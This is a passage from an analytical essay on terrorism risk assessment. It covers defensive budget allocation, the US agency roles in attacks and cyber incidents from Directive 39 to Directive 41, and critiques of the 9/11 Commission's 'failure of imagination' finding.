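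But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it will, in which case he carries it out; otherwise he tries A. Concentrating on B would then save 540,000 lives on average, and spreading the budget would save 576,000. If he cannot find out beforehand, concentrating on B is better, saving an average of 540,000 lives compared with 480,000. The best defence depends on what the attacker can learn, which the defender may not know. Brown and Cox recommend considering the whole range of possibilities and choosing the defence whose worst outcome is least bad.

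In a letter to the journal, Ezell and one of his co-authors answered that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that a method works on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Both replies are sound, but a counterexample does not show how often or by how much the conventional method goes wrong in practice.

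Brown and Cox also wrote that "better risk analysis is easy". The National Research Council shared most of their criticisms but was less confident. It admitted that fully game-theoretic methods "are not yet developed for use on problems with realistic levels ..." and that their assumptions about attackers were open to question. It suggested that, in the meantime, analysts could estimate the risk, ask how terrorists would respond to the resulting defences, and then revise the estimate. This approach keeps the probabilities Ezell and his colleagues wanted but drops the assumption that they stay fixed, which caused the problem in the example of the town with two sites.

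### Unpredictable disasters and predictable attackers

Some natural disasters are as hard to estimate as attacks. The delta of the Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers, east of San Francisco, has about 1,800 kilometres of fragile levees and channels and lies near the San Andreas Fault belt. The aqueduct that starts there carries 60 per cent of the Los Angeles region's fresh water. A large earthquake could break the levees, draw in salt water from the bay and force operators to close the intakes. The National Research Council estimates that if this happened after the spring snowmelt, nine months might pass before the water flowed to Los Angeles again. No such disaster has happened, so analysts have no adequate record to work from.

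JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Defense Department, concluded in 2009 that no one can validate a model that predicts rare events which have not yet occurred. That applies to an earthquake in California's delta as much as to a new kind of terrorist attack. But strengthening the delta's levees will not make the next earthquake strike somewhere else, whereas terrorists can respond to stronger defenses by changing targets. Adaptation therefore makes a risk estimate go out of date when the defender acts on it, a separate problem from the difficulty of estimating rare events.

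Real attackers are often less flexible than the ones in the models. After September 2001, al-Qaeda and its followers kept returning to airliners, although governments had made them some of the best-guarded targets in the world. They changed their method to get past the latest checks, hiding explosives in a shoe in 2001, planning to carry them in drink bottles in 2006, and hiding them in underwear in 2009. In London, bombers attacked the transport system on 7 July 2005, and a second group tried to do the same two weeks later, when the police were on high alert.

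Attackers may also know little about the defences, or be unable to find out which of their plans would work. In the town with two sites, an attacker who always went to A, from habit or because he had not heard about the barrier, would do the same damage as the storm, and the fixed estimate of 15 would be correct.

Habits are a risky basis for prediction, though. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a Pentagon programme for forecasting international crises. Its developers found that a naive model that relied on whether a country had been in crisis before could come close to their target of 80 per cent accuracy. A model that used only this history would miss every new conflict and the end of every existing one.

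### Dividing money between attacks and disasters

Zhuang and Bier asked how a defender should divide spending between terrorism and natural disasters if attackers can adjust their effort. In their model, more defence can make the attacker try harder. In one of their examples, the attacker's effort rises from about 6 units to 12.5 as spending on defence goes from zero to 11.5, and he gives up only when spending reaches 49. At 11.5 the chance of damage has fallen from 8.6 per cent to 5 per cent, but an analyst who assumed constant effort would have expected 3.3 per cent. Extra targets reduce the benefit of protecting each one, because the attacker can turn to those with weaker defences. This strengthens the case for spending on natural disasters and all-hazards measures. Zhuang and Bier thought that the Department of Homeland Security might have put too much emphasis on terrorism, though they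 did not question the value of intelligence or border security. They offered these as qualitative findings, since the real values are hard to estimate. Hausken, Bier and Zhuang (2009), in *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards*, later added all-hazards protection to the model as a separate option.

A measure that is not tied to one site can keep its value against an attacker who switches targets. Suppose the town with two sites pays for a rescue team instead of the barrier, and the team can cut the loss at either site by 40 per cent. The attacker gains nothing by switching, because he can still do more damage at A (60) than at B (48). The expected loss falls from 20 to 12, a saving of 8, for both the attacker and the storm. The barrier is the better purchase against the storm, where it saves 15, but it saves only 4 against this attacker.

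A planner can make that comparison without first deciding whether terrorism or storms are the greater danger overall. The National Research Council concluded that no one could meaningfully combine the two in a single measure, and that "an all-hazards risk assessment is not practical". That is a reason not to put both on one numerical scale, which is a problem for any ranked list of national risks. The committee was more hopeful about comparing particular investments, such as ways of making a community more resilient, because one investment may reduce the harm from several sources.

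Seismologists can estimate how often earthquakes will happen but cannot predict when and where the next one will strike, so governments have concentrated on stronger buildings and quick recovery. The National Research Council thought that this approach might hold lessons for terrorism. Its advantage is that a rescue service does not need to know the next target. However, the figure of 8 is based on the assumption that the attacker does nothing to hinder the rescuers.

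## Who takes charge when a disaster is also an attack

After an attack, rescuers have to share the site with investigators, who want the wreckage left where it fell. The attacker may also have prepared for the rescuers' arrival. In the 1990s, United States policy divided the work between two lead agencies. The FBI led crisis management, the law-enforcement work of preventing, stopping and investigating an attack. FEMA led consequence management, which included rescue, medical care, shelter, repair and other work on the attack's effects.

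President Bill Clinton divided responsibility for responding to terrorism between the FBI and FEMA in the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-39* (1995), which he signed on 21 June, two months after the Oklahoma City bombing. He put the FBI in charge of the federal response at the scene and told FEMA to support it until the attorney general transferred the lead. The directive largely confirmed existing roles, although OODA Loop (2003), a security news site, describes it as a response to the bombing. President Carter's budget director had promised Congress in 1978 that FEMA would deal only with the consequences of terrorism.

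FEMA's *Terrorism Incident Annex to the Federal Response Plan* (1997) sets out the legal basis for the split. Federal law gave the federal government primary authority to prevent and respond to terrorism, with the states assisting. The states had primary authority for managing the consequences, with the federal government assisting. An FBI commander and a city fire chief could therefore both have lawful authority over the same bombed building, with neither reporting to the other.

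### The handover from the FBI to FEMA

When an attack began with a warning, FEMA expected the lead to pass in these steps:

1. The FBI assesses the threat with technical specialists and informs the attorney general, who notifies the president.
2. The local FBI office turns its command post into a joint operations centre. The FBI commander chooses which other agencies to invite, and a FEMA official coordinates the ones that would deal with casualties and damage.
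3. If harm seems imminent, FEMA asks the White House and the governor whether to send teams and supplies in advance.
4. If the president orders a consequence-management response, FEMA opens its own centres. The agencies that would deal with the damage begin to leave the FBI's centre, though FEMA and the FBI keep liaison officers with each other.
5. The attorney general transfers the overall lead to FEMA.

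This sequence suits an attack in which the crisis precedes the casualties, as when police find a bomb and try to disarm it. A bomb that explodes without warning starts both kinds of work at once. FEMA planned for the two agencies to begin together in that case, with FEMA leading one response and supporting the FBI in the other. This left no natural moment for a handover, and Clinton had left the timing to the attorney general.

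Even with a warning, agencies might have to change headquarters just as casualties began. The FBI and FEMA would run separate press centres, and both might want the same aircraft. FEMA expected the senior official from each agency to settle such conflicts on the spot or refer them to their superiors for a decision. It also warned that different authorities might control overlapping perimeters and hinder the response.

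The same specialists often had to serve both leaders. The Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Presidential Decision Directives* describes the agency's experts as supporting the FBI in the crisis phase and FEMA in the consequence phase, although measuring contamination is much the same work in either. Clinton still kept the two leads in 1998, according to a public summary of *Presidential Decision Directive-62* (1998). The attorney general's counterterrorism plan from the same period, which the Justice Department (2014) later posted online, listed "integrating crisis and consequence management" among its goals.

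### What an attack adds at the scene

Rescuers routinely destroy evidence when they cut through steel, hose down fires and carry away rubble that may hold bomb fragments. Firefighters who see a chance of finding someone alive will keep digging, and few detectives would object. The decisions get harder later, when survivors are unlikely but families are still waiting and investigators need the site undisturbed.

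Some attackers target responders. In January 1997 Eric Rudolph bombed an abortion clinic near Atlanta and set a second bomb to explode about an hour later, when police, firefighters and federal agents had gathered outside. It wounded several people. The threat of a second bomb can slow a rescue even when there isn't one, because commanders may hold crews back until someone has searched the area.

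Delay can make a rescue team much less effective. In the earlier example of the town with two sites, a rescue team that cut the loss from an attack by 40 per cent saved 8 units a year. If fear of a second bomb delayed the team so much that it cut the loss by only 20 per cent, it would save 4 units a year, the same as the barrier that the attacker could avoid by switching targets. The team would still be useful, but no longer a better purchase than the barrier against that attacker.

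An investigation also limits the information that responders can see. The FBI's guidelines and its contingency plans for nuclear, chemical and biological incidents were classified, so most of the people who would work beside its agents could not read them. FBI reports from the scene were restricted too. FEMA staff with access were to review them and pass on anything that affected the rescue, so a fire chief depended on those staff to recognise what mattered to firefighters.

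Finally, the attacker may still be active. When officials warn residents which streets to avoid, they also reveal to the attacker where the police are. Officials can withhold some details, but residents need other details to protect themselves.

### Oklahoma City: a single explosion

The Oklahoma City bombing happened before Clinton signed Directive 39, so it tested the older arrangements that he later confirmed. The city's fire department took charge of the rescue while the FBI ran the investigation. Agents found the rear axle of the bomber's truck nearby and used its identification number to trace the truck to a rental office in Kansas.

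About an hour and a half after the explosion, someone saw what looked like a second bomb. Police ordered everyone out, and rescuers had to leave people trapped in the wreckage. The object turned out to be an inert missile that federal agents had used for training. Work resumed after about 45 minutes, and the fire department used the pause to keep untrained volunteers out of the building. At about the time of the alarm, a state trooper had stopped McVeigh for driving without a number plate, but the FBI did not connect him with the bombing until two days later.

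The state's emergency management department reported jammed telephone lines and difficulty controlling who entered the site. A large gas explosion could have caused both problems. The division of labour worked fairly well, but conditions were favourable. The danger from the attacker had ended within hours, so for the next two weeks the rescuers' work was much like work at any collapsed building. There was also only one site, and rescuers and agents could work out in person who went where.

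### The anthrax letters: an attack in progress

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. Doctors rather than police discovered the attack. Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, was in hospital with inhalational anthrax before anyone found a letter, and the federal health secretary at first suggested the cause might be natural.

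Stevens died on 5 October. The letters to the senators were postmarked 9 October, so the attacker probably sent them while health investigators were still tracing the first infection. Those letters contained a finer powder than the earlier ones. Whether the attacker was reacting to the investigation is unknown, but the danger changed while officials were responding to it.

Detectives and disease investigators wanted to ask patients many of the same questions, including where they had been and what post they had opened, but they needed the answers for different purposes. Health officials needed to publicise the sources of exposure quickly so that other people could get antibiotics. The FBI had to be able to prove in court who had handled each sample, and it had reasons to keep details out of the newspapers, where a suspect could read them.

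A Senate aide opened one of the letters on 15 October. Health officials gave antibiotics to people in the building but thought sealed envelopes posed little risk to postal workers. In fact, sorting machines had squeezed spores out through the paper. The Washington sorting centre that had handled the letter stayed open until 21 October, and two of its workers died, which required no further decision by the attacker.

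The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the public-health response in October 2003. It found that earlier planning and exercises had helped, but that local and state officials had not foreseen how much coordination they would need and had trouble getting guidance to doctors. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, struggled to handle incoming information and to keep health officials, the media and the public informed. Most of these failings would also have mattered in a natural epidemic, but they were worse here because each new letter could start another outbreak elsewhere.

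The FBI concluded in 2010 that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher who had helped examine the powder from the Senate letter. He had killed himself in 2008, so no court tested the case, and a National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the adversary was one of the experts advising the investigation. The handover in FEMA's annex was of little use in this case because the attacks had no single scene and no point at which the crisis had ended and the consequences remained.

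### One command structure for every incident

President George W. Bush abandoned the distinction between crisis and consequence management on 28 February 2003, when he declared in Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5 that the government would treat them as "a single, integrated function". He made the secretary of homeland security the principal federal official for managing domestic incidents, and ordered a National Response Plan and a national system for managing incidents of every kind.

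The core of that system was the incident command system, a standard set of roles that lets several agencies work under one chain of command. Fire services in California had developed it after the 1970 wildfires, when crews from different agencies used different terms and radio systems and often had no common plan. An incident commander sets the objectives. Under the commander, an operations chief directs the work, a planning chief tracks events and prepares the next period's plan, a logistics chief finds supplies, and a finance chief records the costs. Each person reports to one supervisor, who should manage roughly three to seven people.

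If several agencies have legal authority over an incident, they can form a unified command. Their commanders agree on objectives and approve a single plan, which one operations chief carries out. At a bombed building, for example, the fire chief and the FBI commander might agree that crews will search the east side while agents photograph the west. Each commander keeps their own agency's legal powers. FEMA later added an optional intelligence and investigations function to give detectives a regular place in the structure.

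Bush also directed that, from the 2005 fiscal year, federal agencies make adoption of the system a condition of preparedness grants to local governments, as far as the law allowed.

### Whether the merger solved the problem

There is fairly good evidence that a common command structure helps. In *The Consequences to National Security of Jurisdictional Gray Areas* (2014), Edward Pearson, a deputy fire chief in Washington, compared the responses to Hurricane Katrina, the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 and a mass shooting at the Washington Navy Yard the same year. He concluded that incident command reduced uncertainty about who was in charge wherever it was used. The comparison covers only three events, and Pearson helped make decisions during the Navy Yard shooting.

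The Pentagon on 11 September 2001 is a better case. Arlington County's fire department commanded the response while FBI agents worked on the same site. Crews had to withdraw several times because of reports of approaching aircraft. On 21 September, after the fire and rescue work was over, the fire department handed command to the FBI. In its after-action report, the county credited the incident command system and the good relations the two organisations had already built.

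At the Pentagon, the FBI took over after others had led the response, whereas Directive 39 had the FBI lead first. This handover took place 17 months before Bush issued Directive 5. The people at the scene had therefore solved much of the problem themselves, and Directive 5 spread a method that already worked in some places.

Others thought the merger had only hidden the division. In a 2004 essay republished by the Risk and Resilience Hub, the public administration scholar William Waugh argued that the old split had treated local responders as merely dealing with the effects of attacks, and had made their preparedness seem less important than that of the police and the military. Officials had dropped the terms, he wrote, but "the priority still seems to be on crisis management". His complaint was about money and attention, which reorganising command at the scene would not change.

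Directive 5 gives this view some support. In it, Bush left the attorney general in charge of investigating terrorism and coordinating the police work to stop further attacks, so the FBI and the rescuers still had different leaders in Washington. Pearson also found that emergency managers and homeland security officials defined "all-hazards" differently, which led them to compete over command and resources.

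The response to the Boston Marathon bombing shows that unified command is most useful at a fixed scene. Massachusetts's official review, published in December 2014, praised the unified command that agencies set up after two bombs exploded near the finishing line. It was more critical of the search for the bombers four days later, when commanders had much less control. Many officers went to the suburb of Watertown on their own initiative, and some fired without proper discipline.

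Incident command has largely solved the problem of dividing up a known site. It does not establish whose decision prevails when the FBI and the rescuers cannot agree, and it is less useful when nobody knows where the next site will be.

### Three leads for cyberattacks

President Barack Obama brought back separate leads for cyber incidents in Presidential Policy Directive 41, which he issued in July 2016. The FBI leads the threat response, which means investigating the attack and pursuing those behind it. The Department of Homeland Security leads the asset response, which is the technical work of helping victims protect and restore their systems. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), created in 2018, now does this work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support.

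For a significant incident, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. According to the Associated Press' *Citing cyber 'revolution,' Obama issues attack response plan* (2016), the accompanying severity scale has six levels. The high-level federal response starts at level three, for an attack likely to affect public safety, the economy, national security or other US interests. Level five, or "black", is an imminent threat to critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or lives.

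| Directive | Pursuing the attacker | Dealing with the damage | How the work is joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 39 (1995) | FBI | States, with FEMA's help | FBI leads until the attorney general transfers the lead |
| Directive 5 (2003) | Attorney general, usually through the FBI | States, with federal help | Secretary of homeland security coordinates; agencies can form a unified command at the scene |
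| Directive 41 (2016) | FBI | The victim, with help from the Department of Homeland Security | Agencies form a coordination group |

In a cyber incident, all three kinds of work are meant to happen at once, so there is no handover. This is an improvement on Directive 39, because an intrusion is often more like the anthrax letters than like Oklahoma City. The attacker may still be inside the network when repairs begin, and may have reached other victims nobody has identified.

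Rescue can still conflict with preserving evidence. A hospital that has lost its patient records wants to wipe the infected computers and restart them, but wiping them can destroy the traces that investigators need. Investigators or intelligence officers may even want to leave the intruder alone for a while to learn who he is, although he could do more damage in the meantime. The hospital usually owns the machines, so in practice it makes many of these decisions itself.

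Officials may also have to act before they know whether there is an attacker. In November 2026 a series of outages grounded flights and disrupted banks and Microsoft services. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee on 18 November that the outages were separate incidents caused by maintenance and technical changes, not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. Unnamed sources linked most of them to a rush to repair software weaknesses with AI. Senator Chuck Schumer wanted a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation. Banks and airlines had to restore service either way, but an attack would have brought in the FBI and might have changed which systems were safe to restart.

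### The status of the cyber rules in late 2026

Directive 41 and the 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which puts it into practice, both appear to still be in force. A presidential directive normally stays in force until a later president revokes or replaces it. In December 2025, four unnamed people told Nextgov/FCW that the Trump administration planned to re-examine Directive 41, but they cautioned that the plans could change (*Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, 2025).

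The Trump administration published its cyber strategy in March 2026. Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026) describes it as mostly a statement of vision, with specific instructions left for a later implementation plan. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) rescinded two older directives on the security of sensitive government systems, but not Directive 41, which concerns the response to attacks.

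The evidence on the response plan is more direct. *ΗΠΑ* (2026), an account of Newsweek's reporting in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, still described the 2016 plan as the existing framework on 28 November 2026. CISA had published a draft update in December 2024 and taken comments until 14 February 2025. The draft keeps the three leads, according to Newsweek passages quoted in Michael Snyder's newsletter post *The U.S. Government Has Developed A Plan*. This confirmation is second-hand, and a classified order could have changed the arrangements without public notice.

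The organisations behind the plan have changed more than the plan itself. By March 2026 CISA had lost at least a third of its staff, according to Axios. In October it published a strategy that gives lower priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. A month later Clayton took temporary charge of the White House cyber office while keeping his intelligence post, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The official responsible for one of Directive 41's three leads was then also running the president's cyber policy staff.

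Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reported on 25 November that CISA would hire 200 "mission-critical" staff and expected to add at least 400 more. The White House also planned to reorganise its cyber teams through the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. This could change who settles disputes between the FBI and CISA, even if Directive 41 is unchanged.

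## Foreseeing an attack: the 9/11 Commission's "failure of imagination"

Incident command and the separate leads for cyberattacks take effect only after someone notices an attack or receives a warning of one. In the summer of 2001, American intelligence agencies had many warnings that al-Qaeda was planning something large, but all 19 hijackers still got through airport security on 11 September. The National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, usually called the 9/11 Commission, investigated why. Its five Republicans and five Democrats issued a unanimous report in July 2004.

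*Foresight-and Hindsight*, the eleventh chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, sorts the government's failures into imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Neither President Clinton nor President Bush had found a policy that would end al-Qaeda's use of Afghanistan as a base. The agencies still relied on capabilities from the late Cold War, and the military's air defenders planned only for hijacked planes arriving from overseas. In one failure of management, the CIA learned in January 2000 that a future hijacker had a US visa and did not tell the FBI. The Commission called imagination the most important failure because it did not believe leaders had understood how grave the threat was.

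The 9/11 Commission was judging the White House, the intelligence agencies, the military and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which set the security rules for airlines, but not FEMA's planning model. It did examine the rescue, which it described as improvised. In New York the agencies lacked a unified command and had trouble communicating, yet all but about a hundred of the thousands of civilians who worked below the impact zones escaped.

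### How the record of past deaths misled officials

Before September 2001, al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. A week before the attacks, Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, complained in a note that some officials treated the group as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months. At that rate, it would have taken more than two centuries to kill the nearly 3,000 people who died in the attacks. Even Clarke, who was trying to alarm his superiors, asked them to imagine an attack that killed hundreds.

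Averaging past losses is a reasonable way to start estimating flood risk, but al-Qaeda was trying to do more damage than it had done before. US intelligence agencies had predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States as early as July 1995, in a National Intelligence Estimate (their joint judgement on a subject) that listed civil aviation, Wall Street, the White House and the Capitol among the vulnerable points. They updated the estimate in 1997, but mentioned Osama bin Laden in only three sentences and didn't mention al-Qaeda. They produced no further national estimate on terrorism before the 9/11 attacks.

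The Commission also quotes a former head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, who wrote a few months before September 2001 that it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism around catastrophic attacks, since most terrorism was not catastrophic. He was right about most terrorism, but one very large attack can do more harm than all the ordinary ones together, so the typical attack was a poor guide to how much effort the problem deserved.

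Clinton, Bush and their advisers told the commissioners that they had understood bin Laden was dangerous. The commissioners inferred from the slow pace of policy that none of these officials had fully grasped how many people al-Qaeda might kill, or how soon. That inference is plausible, though leaders can also be slow to act on a danger they understand. Clinton was facing impeachment and a possible war with Serbia when al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in 1998, and his advisers found none of the military options attractive.

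### The four steps, applied to aircraft

After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence agencies spent decades working out how to avoid another surprise attack, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. The Commission found that nearly all their methods had four steps in common:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs where feasible.
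4. Adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least arrange for an earlier warning.

The Counterterrorist Center had used such methods to study al-Qaeda's interest in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not to study the use of aircraft as weapons.

For the first step, the center could have formed a "red team", a group of analysts who plan an attack as the enemy would. The team could have drawn on several earlier plots and reports. Algerian hijackers seized an airliner in 1994, most likely to blow it up over Paris but possibly to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 a man who had helped plan to bomb a dozen airliners over the Pacific told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 American intelligence received an uncorroborated report that a group of Libyans hoped to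 crash a plane into the World Trade Center.

The FAA's security intelligence office came closest to doing this work. In August 1999 it wrote a paper on the danger of a hijacking by bin Laden's followers. One of the paper's few scenarios was a "suicide hijacking operation", which the office judged unlikely and called "an option of last resort". It assumed that the hijackers' main aim would be to free captives, including Omar Abdel Rahman, an Islamist cleric imprisoned in the United States for his part in a plot to blow up New York landmarks. It reasoned that hijackers would need time to negotiate an exchange of hostages for prisoners, and that killing everyone on board would end the negotiation.

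Intelligence reports in late 1998 gave that assumption some support, because they described just such a plan. But the conclusion depended on the assumption about what al-Qaeda wanted. The CIA knew more about al-Qaeda's aims and could have challenged the assumption, but it wrote no assessments of possible hijackings.

The commissioners believed that a red team would soon have noticed the plotters' main difficulty, finding someone willing to die who could also fly a large jet. No terrorist group had managed this before. This difficulty leads to the second step, identifying signs of such a plot. One sign would be a suspected terrorist training on large jets or trying to buy an advanced flight simulator.

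The third step was for the agencies to tell their staff to look for those signs and report them, which they did not do. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorists' interest in aviation training in Arizona. In August federal agents arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had aroused suspicion at a Minnesota flight school by asking for fast-track training on large jets. The CIA's director, George Tenet, received a briefing on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The acting director of the FBI, whose agents were handling the case, did not hear about it until 11 September. News of the arrest had no effect on the government's warnings, because nobody had decided beforehand what it would mean.

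The fourth step was defence. A computer system selected more than half of the 19 hijackers for extra inspection that day, but the rules required airlines to inspect only their checked luggage. The FAA could have extended the search to the passengers. It could also have put air marshals on domestic flights, strengthened cockpit doors and warned crews to expect a different kind of hijacker from the one they had trained for. These measures work against almost anyone trying to seize an aircraft, so officials could have adopted them without knowing the date, the target or the plotters' names.

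Even with better aircraft security, al-Qaeda could still have switched to other targets. By 2004, over 90 per cent of the $5.3 billion spent each year on the new Transportation Security Administration went to aviation. The 9/11 Commission called this fighting "the last war" and warned that terrorists might turn to ships, railways or mass transit.

### Making imagination a routine

The Commission wrote, "Imagination is not a gift usually associated with bureaucracies." It wanted to make imagining attacks routine, even bureaucratic, and thought this would take more than finding an expert with the right idea.

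In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president's permission to shoot, and they had no procedure for getting it. The exercise ended without a clear solution. Clarke later said he owed his awareness of the danger more to Tom Clancy's novels than to intelligence warnings.

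While preparing an exercise about a war in Korea, military planners considered adding a similar scenario, in which a hijacked airliner from overseas would crash into the Pentagon. They dropped it because they decided that it was unrealistic and would distract from the main subject.

A routine would assign particular people to work through all four steps for each serious enemy. Planners usually list hazards and rank them by how often they have happened. No one had ever carried out a suicide hijacking in the United States, so such a ranking would have put it at or near the bottom. A red team starts instead with what the enemy wants and can do. Terrorists had already used trucks as suicide weapons, and in October 2000 al-Qaeda used a boat against the destroyer USS Cole. The commissioners thought using an aircraft was only a small step further.

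The Commission's method produces a list of signs to watch for and weaknesses to fix, without an annual probability. This avoids the false precision of the threat estimates that the National Research Council criticised in 2010, but it gives officials no basis for deciding how much to spend. Officials are supposed to concentrate on the most dangerous possibilities, but the method has no rule for choosing between a terrible plot that is barely feasible and a smaller one that would be easy.

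The method also came from preparing for a Soviet attack, which would have required large movements of troops, aircraft or ships that are hard to hide. Al-Qaeda sent fewer men than an army platoon. The most useful sign the commissioners could suggest was flight training, which many harmless people also take.

After 2001 the CIA tried to make its analysts think more freely. Jami Miscik, its deputy director for intelligence, told a House committee that analysts had met science-fiction writers and Hollywood directors and screenwriters, according to Government Executive's *Intelligence officials deny lack of imagination* (2004). She also wanted the agency to protect employees who disagreed with their colleagues. Meeting writers and directors helps only with the first step, which the government had handled best before the attacks. Protecting dissenters might have helped more if one of them had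 questioned the FAA's assumptions about al-Qaeda's aims.

### Whether imagination was what failed

The chapter's evidence doesn't fit the phrase "failure of imagination" very well. The Commission wrote that a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined", and that the methods for detecting surprise attacks "were not really tried". The FAA, Clarke and the military had each thought of something close to what happened, as had a Justice Department lawyer who studied the legal problems of shooting down a hijacked plane. None of them had both the job and the authority to turn the idea into a search for suspects or an order to the airlines, which looks more like a failure of management.

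Kean, the Commission's chairman, told the public that the attacks were "above all, a failure of imagination", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *9/11 Report Assails Failures*. Most people who heard that would conclude that nobody had thought of using an airliner as a weapon. The phrase is easier to defend as a description of how officials misjudged the scale of the danger, or of what organisations did with their staff's ideas.

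One episode in the Commission's report suggests that the agencies could perform much better without new ideas. In December 1999 Jordanian police arrested al-Qaeda members who were planning bombings, and a US customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives into the country for an attack on Los Angeles airport. The arrests were on the evening news, and the public was already nervous about computer failures at the new year. For a few weeks the FBI shared information it normally kept to itself, and intelligence reached local police and airport managers who had never seen it before. In the summer of 2001 the warnings were again alarming, but there was little news coverage and the FBI's field offices did not mobilise. The two periods differed in more than publicity, so the comparison cannot prove that more attention would have stopped the hijackers.

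In *Testimony Before the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, William Odom (2004), a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, called the finding a truism, saying that a lack of imagination can explain almost any intelligence failure. He blamed political leaders first, since they had not asked the agencies the right questions or adopted effective policies. He thought that the president should appoint more imaginative people and that Congress could not create imagination by passing laws. Congress can, however, require an agency to form a red team or write an estimate, and the commissioners wanted to make this work routine so that it would not depend on having a gifted person in the right office.

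Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, who testified at the same hearing, agreed in *The Limitations of Imagination* (2004) that there was "much truth" in the finding but thought many intelligence failures have other causes. For example, American analysts had considered that Iraq might invade Kuwait and that India and Pakistan might test nuclear weapons, but they were surprised because they misjudged what those governments would decide.

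O'Hanlon argued that in other cases officials know about a danger but spend too little on it. In 2004, New York had about 500 police officers working on intelligence and counterterrorism, while Los Angeles, which had been Ressam's target, had about 35 and Chicago had fewer than 10. O'Hanlon attributed the gap partly to money and partly to many cities' belief that terrorists would not attack them because none had succeeded there before. The second reason supports the Commission, which had warned against relying on the past record in this way.

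### Hindsight and the number of possible plots

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, published a dissent from the Commission's report in the New York Times in August 2004 and expanded it into a book. His main objection was that nobody can reliably prevent surprise attacks. Investigators know after an attack which earlier intelligence reports mattered, but beforehand the same reports fit many explanations, and analysts tend to choose the one that agrees with what they already believe.

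*U.S. Intelligence Organization and Policy*, a 2008 Alberta Law Review article reviewing Posner's work, sets out his reasons. An enemy can plant false information and change a plan he thinks has been discovered. A country cannot be strong everywhere. Officials stop listening to analysts who repeatedly raise false alarms. Anderson (2005), in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*, describes the book's message as frankly pessimistic, with the limits of prevention "probably already reached".

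Clarke's testimony lends Posner some support. Clarke told the commissioners that the government received tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings about terrorism, so one about a suicide hijacking would have been hard to notice. Even a very good test would produce many false alarms. Suppose agencies receive 10,000 warnings, one of which is real, and their test has a 99 per cent chance of flagging the real one but also flags 1 per cent of the rest. They would have about 100 false alarms to investigate alongside the real plot, and no actual test of terrorism warnings is likely to be that accurate.

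The commissioners acknowledged the danger of hindsight at the start of the chapter, quoting the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on how much clearer the signals before Pearl Harbor looked afterwards. Their use of the FAA's paper is fair, because it dates from two years before the attacks. Their belief that a red team would quickly have identified the shortage of suicidal pilots is less convincing, because by 2004 everyone knew how the hijackers had solved that problem. A red team in 1999 might have spent its time on Clarke's idea, a small jet full of explosives, and would then have watched for different signs.

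A better answer to the complaint about too many plots is that officials do not have to guess which one is coming if a single defence, such as a strong cockpit door, works against many of them. But this only narrows the problem. O'Hanlon and his Brookings colleagues had proposed defending, as far as possible, against any attack that a small group could carry out and that would cause mass casualties or enormous economic damage. That rule led them to worry about chemical plants, lorries with hazardous cargo, skyscrapers, private aircraft, trains and missiles fired at airliners. The list is sensible, but defending against everything on it would be very expensive, and it leaves out the attacks nobody thought of. The White House's 2026 resilience strategy instead rejected speculative scenarios.

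O'Hanlon also worried about too much imagination, which he defined as "assuming things to be real just because they could be". His example was the case for invading Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration could imagine an alliance between Saddam Hussein and al-Qaeda and suggested there might be one, though intelligence agencies had repeatedly found no good evidence for it.

The Commission's method is meant to guard against this by having analysts collect evidence about an imagined plot before anyone treats it as real. This safeguard worked within the agencies on al-Qaeda, but the administration ignored the result. The agencies themselves went wrong on nuclear weapons. They had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and did not want to repeat the mistake, so they gave too much weight to flimsy reports that Iraq was trying to buy uranium and centrifuge parts. A list of telltale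 signs can make ambiguous evidence look like confirmation, and a red team that has just spent months imagining a plot may be especially prone to this error.

### Whether the reforms followed from the diagnosis

The Commission's best-known proposals were a national counterterrorism centre and a national intelligence director with authority over all the intelligence agencies. Congress adopted the main ones in December 2004. Critics questioned how these proposals addressed the failure of imagination.

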